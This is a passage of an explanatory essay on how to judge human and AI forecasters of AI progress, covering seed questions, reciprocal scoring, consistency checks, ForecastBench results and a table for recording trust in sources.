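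Unpublished experiments are another good source of seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines predictions about a randomised trial that tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. The forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Such estimates help show whether a seed question matters for the larger risk.

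The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find seed questions systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 24 people, mostly experts, to build "conditional trees" about AI risk. These trees link a distant outcome to nearer events that would change an expert's estimate of it, and those events can serve as seed questions.

AI seed questions are rarely independent, which gives an analyst much less reason to dismiss an expert for a low score. The flood panel had 47 seed answers, but several came from the same measuring station, so Cooke and Goossens counted them as only 10 when comparing the experts' performance with other studies. Ten benchmark results from one year are similarly related, as were the three from the 2022 tournament. If Ruth's and Paul's ten questions counted as four, the same answers would give them calibration scores of 0.90 and 0.11, and Paul's weight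 would rise from 1% to 28%.

### Predicting what another group will say

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that have no usable seed questions and will not resolve for decades. An organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters who do not communicate, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pays those who come closest.

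If you think there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe, and you expect the other group to examine the same evidence carefully, your best prediction of its median is about 30%. You also have a reason to research the question properly, because the others probably will. When the inventors tested the method on questions that did resolve, forecasters paid for predicting the other group's median were about as accurate as those paid for being right about the outcome.

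The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it may reward conformity. An engineer who has seen a dangerous failure inside an AI company might believe that the risk is 60% but expect outsiders to say 20%. The scoring rewards the engineer for reporting 20%, so the group loses the information it most needs. A well-known estimate can also encourage conformity. If everyone expects the others to stay close to Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI, everyone can score well by saying 10%, whether or not it is right.

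Organisers can reduce the loss by asking each forecaster for two numbers, their own probability and a prediction of the other group's median. Only the prediction earns money. The engineer would then report 60% and 20%, and the organiser could see the gap and ask what the engineer knows. But the payment gives the engineer no incentive to report the 60% honestly. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when skilled people share most of the evidence, and worst when one person knows something important that the others don't.

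### Finding contradictions

An analyst can also look for contradictions in an expert's forecasts, most simply by asking the same question in two forms. An expert who gives 2035 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely should give about 50% when asked, some days later, for the chance of AGI by 2035. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, these two forms produced very different dates, but each person answered only one. Asking the same person both would show whose forecasts depend on the wording.

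Another check is whether probabilities add up. If an expert gives a 60% chance that AI will replace the best researchers by 2030 and a 55% chance that it won't, the total is 115%. Someone who bet at those odds could be made to lose money whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI by asking models for the probability that a share price will move in a certain way, that it won't, and that several such movements will happen together.

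Conditional forecasts allow a more demanding check. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance of full research automation by 2030, a 50% chance of mass unemployment by 2035 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it does not. The overall chance of mass unemployment should then be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%.

If the expert says 15% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The arithmetic does not show which.

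Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but Daniel Paleka and colleagues found in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. Failing a consistency check is therefore some evidence against a source, at least when the source is an AI.

### Using the reasons

What should a forecaster do after finding a contradiction? Adjusting the numbers until they add up is easy, but it may not bring them much closer to the truth. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several repairs on forecasts by an AI system. The table shows how each changed the Brier score, where a reduction is an improvement:

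| Repair | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a nearby set with no contradictions | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model without special training to reconcile them | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% |
| The same training without the reasoning | −2.7% |

The first two repairs removed every contradiction, and the third removed 82–90% of them, depending on the measure. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the recorded reasoning. If one forecast relies on an old news report and a related forecast relies on a newer one, someone who reads the reasons for both can see which forecast to change.

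Human experts can record their reasons too. In the nuclear safety studies behind the 1999 guide, every expert explained their answers in writing, and the organisers published the explanations. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents the probabilities and reasons given by three AI forecasting systems beside the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community.

Written reasons can also let others test a distant forecast early. An expert might predict full research automation by 2029 because the share of AI-written experiments that fail is halving every year. Anyone with access to the experiments can check the failure rate next year, and if it has not fallen, the forecast has lost its support. This works less well when the expert relies on tacit knowledge, because the reasons they can write down may not be the ones that led to the forecast.

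### AI systems as trusted forecasters

AI forecasting systems suit these tests well because they can answer hundreds of seed questions and record their reasoning each time. But they are harder to test on past events, because their training data may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, reports that telling models to pretend not to know the outcomes does not solve this problem. Fair tests therefore use events that have not happened yet.

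ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one such test. It takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms and generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics. Epoch AI explains that the scores adjust for question difficulty, so forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. Few people had expected parity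 this soon. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems were not competing with anyone on current questions. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. The institute had warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection is strong against ForecastBench but weaker against the general claim of parity. Wilson reports that a team of bots also tied statistically with current professionals in the summer FutureEval contest.

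The choice of questions could also favour AI. Good Judgment pointed out that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really about data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters who expected an early AI victory thought it would mean little. One noted that if organisers test enough systems, one will eventually pass by luck.

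The most serious objection is that forecasters may be copying the market prices they are shown. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity between them on market questions may therefore show only that both are about as good as the market.

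de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a skilled forecaster's reasons for trusting the systems more than before. In 2025 de Neufville thought that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later de Neufville considered them close, mainly because an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, a system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but also reports that these systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

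### Which skills carry over?

Most of these tests use questions that resolve within months, but people who consult a forecaster about AI policy often want to know what would happen if they acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

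Causal questions are harder still. Suppose a forecaster expects a weak economy if the Democrats win an election. The forecaster may think that Democratic policies would harm the economy, or that voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weak. The conditional forecast can be right in either case, but voters can learn about the effects of their choice from it only if it is based on the effects of the policies.

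In the real world, nobody can observe both what happened after a decision and what would have happened without it. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by testing 24 language models on simulated worlds. They paused each simulation, gave the models a report on it, and then ran it forward about 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event.

In a strategy game, models revised their forecasts after receiving one fact about the future. When the fact mattered, they moved in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts did not improve. For example, if the true probability rises from 40% to 50% and a model raises its forecast from 40% to 70%, its error grows from 10 points to 20. The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models that answered every question predicted the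 effects of vaccination better than a simple method that did not account for the vaccine.

Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. In the strategy game, the average error in forecasts of quantities more than doubled between the nearest and furthest horizons. At the furthest, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with at most 25% for well-calibrated forecasts. The models underestimated growth both in the game and in historical data on measles in the United States.

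AI progress is also a fast-growing quantity, so this weakness may affect forecasts about it. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. However, Lee and colleagues used general-purpose models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, so specialised forecasting systems may do better. The evidence that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions is weak for human forecasters too. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk.

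### When AI forecasters agree

Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7% and Preseen 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The two systems also gave similar answers, 1% and 2.2%, on the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI. Alexander did not defer to them there, because the treaty question seemed too unlike the ones they had forecast well.

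The agreement between the systems is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually build them on one of a few leading language models, which share much of their training text, and the systems search the same internet.

In a simulated city, all 24 models shared the error of overestimating the probability of a set of rare events. The true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, so averaging all the models together could not bring the result below 5%. The more capable models overestimated less, so choosing a better model would help more than adding others.

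Some developers try to reduce the overlap. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the maker of one successful bot added Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. A forecaster can do the same by choosing systems that disagree for different reasons, or by combining an AI system with people who have information it cannot get online.

### A record of sources

A forecaster can record the results of these checks in a table with one row for each source. Each row should give the reason for trusting the source, any test it has passed, its overlap with other sources, and what would end the trust. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) warns that past competence does not guarantee future reliability, because the quality of a source can change. It is best to fill in the last column before new evidence arrives, because it is easy to make excuses for a trusted source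 afterwards.

For forecasts about automating AI research, the record might look like this, with illustrative limits in the last column:

| Source | Reason for trust | Test passed | Overlap | What would end the trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's 60% by the end of 2028 | Knows AI development from inside and explains the evidence | None for dates like this | Inside view of Anthropic, which METR also studied | AI does under half of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision at the end of 2027, and Clark still says 60% |
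| METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace | Spent 11 weeks with internal data | None yet, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence | The AI Futures Project's February 2027 date depends on it | A repeat study of the same months finds little acceleration |
| Superforecasters | Good records on short-range questions | Predicted the laboratory trial better than specialists, but underestimated AI benchmarks | Read much of the same public evidence as one another | Their AI forecasts are too low for two more years |
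| An AI forecasting system | Matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | Short-range questions only | Market prices, and other systems that use the same language model | It adds nothing to the market price over the next 100 questions |
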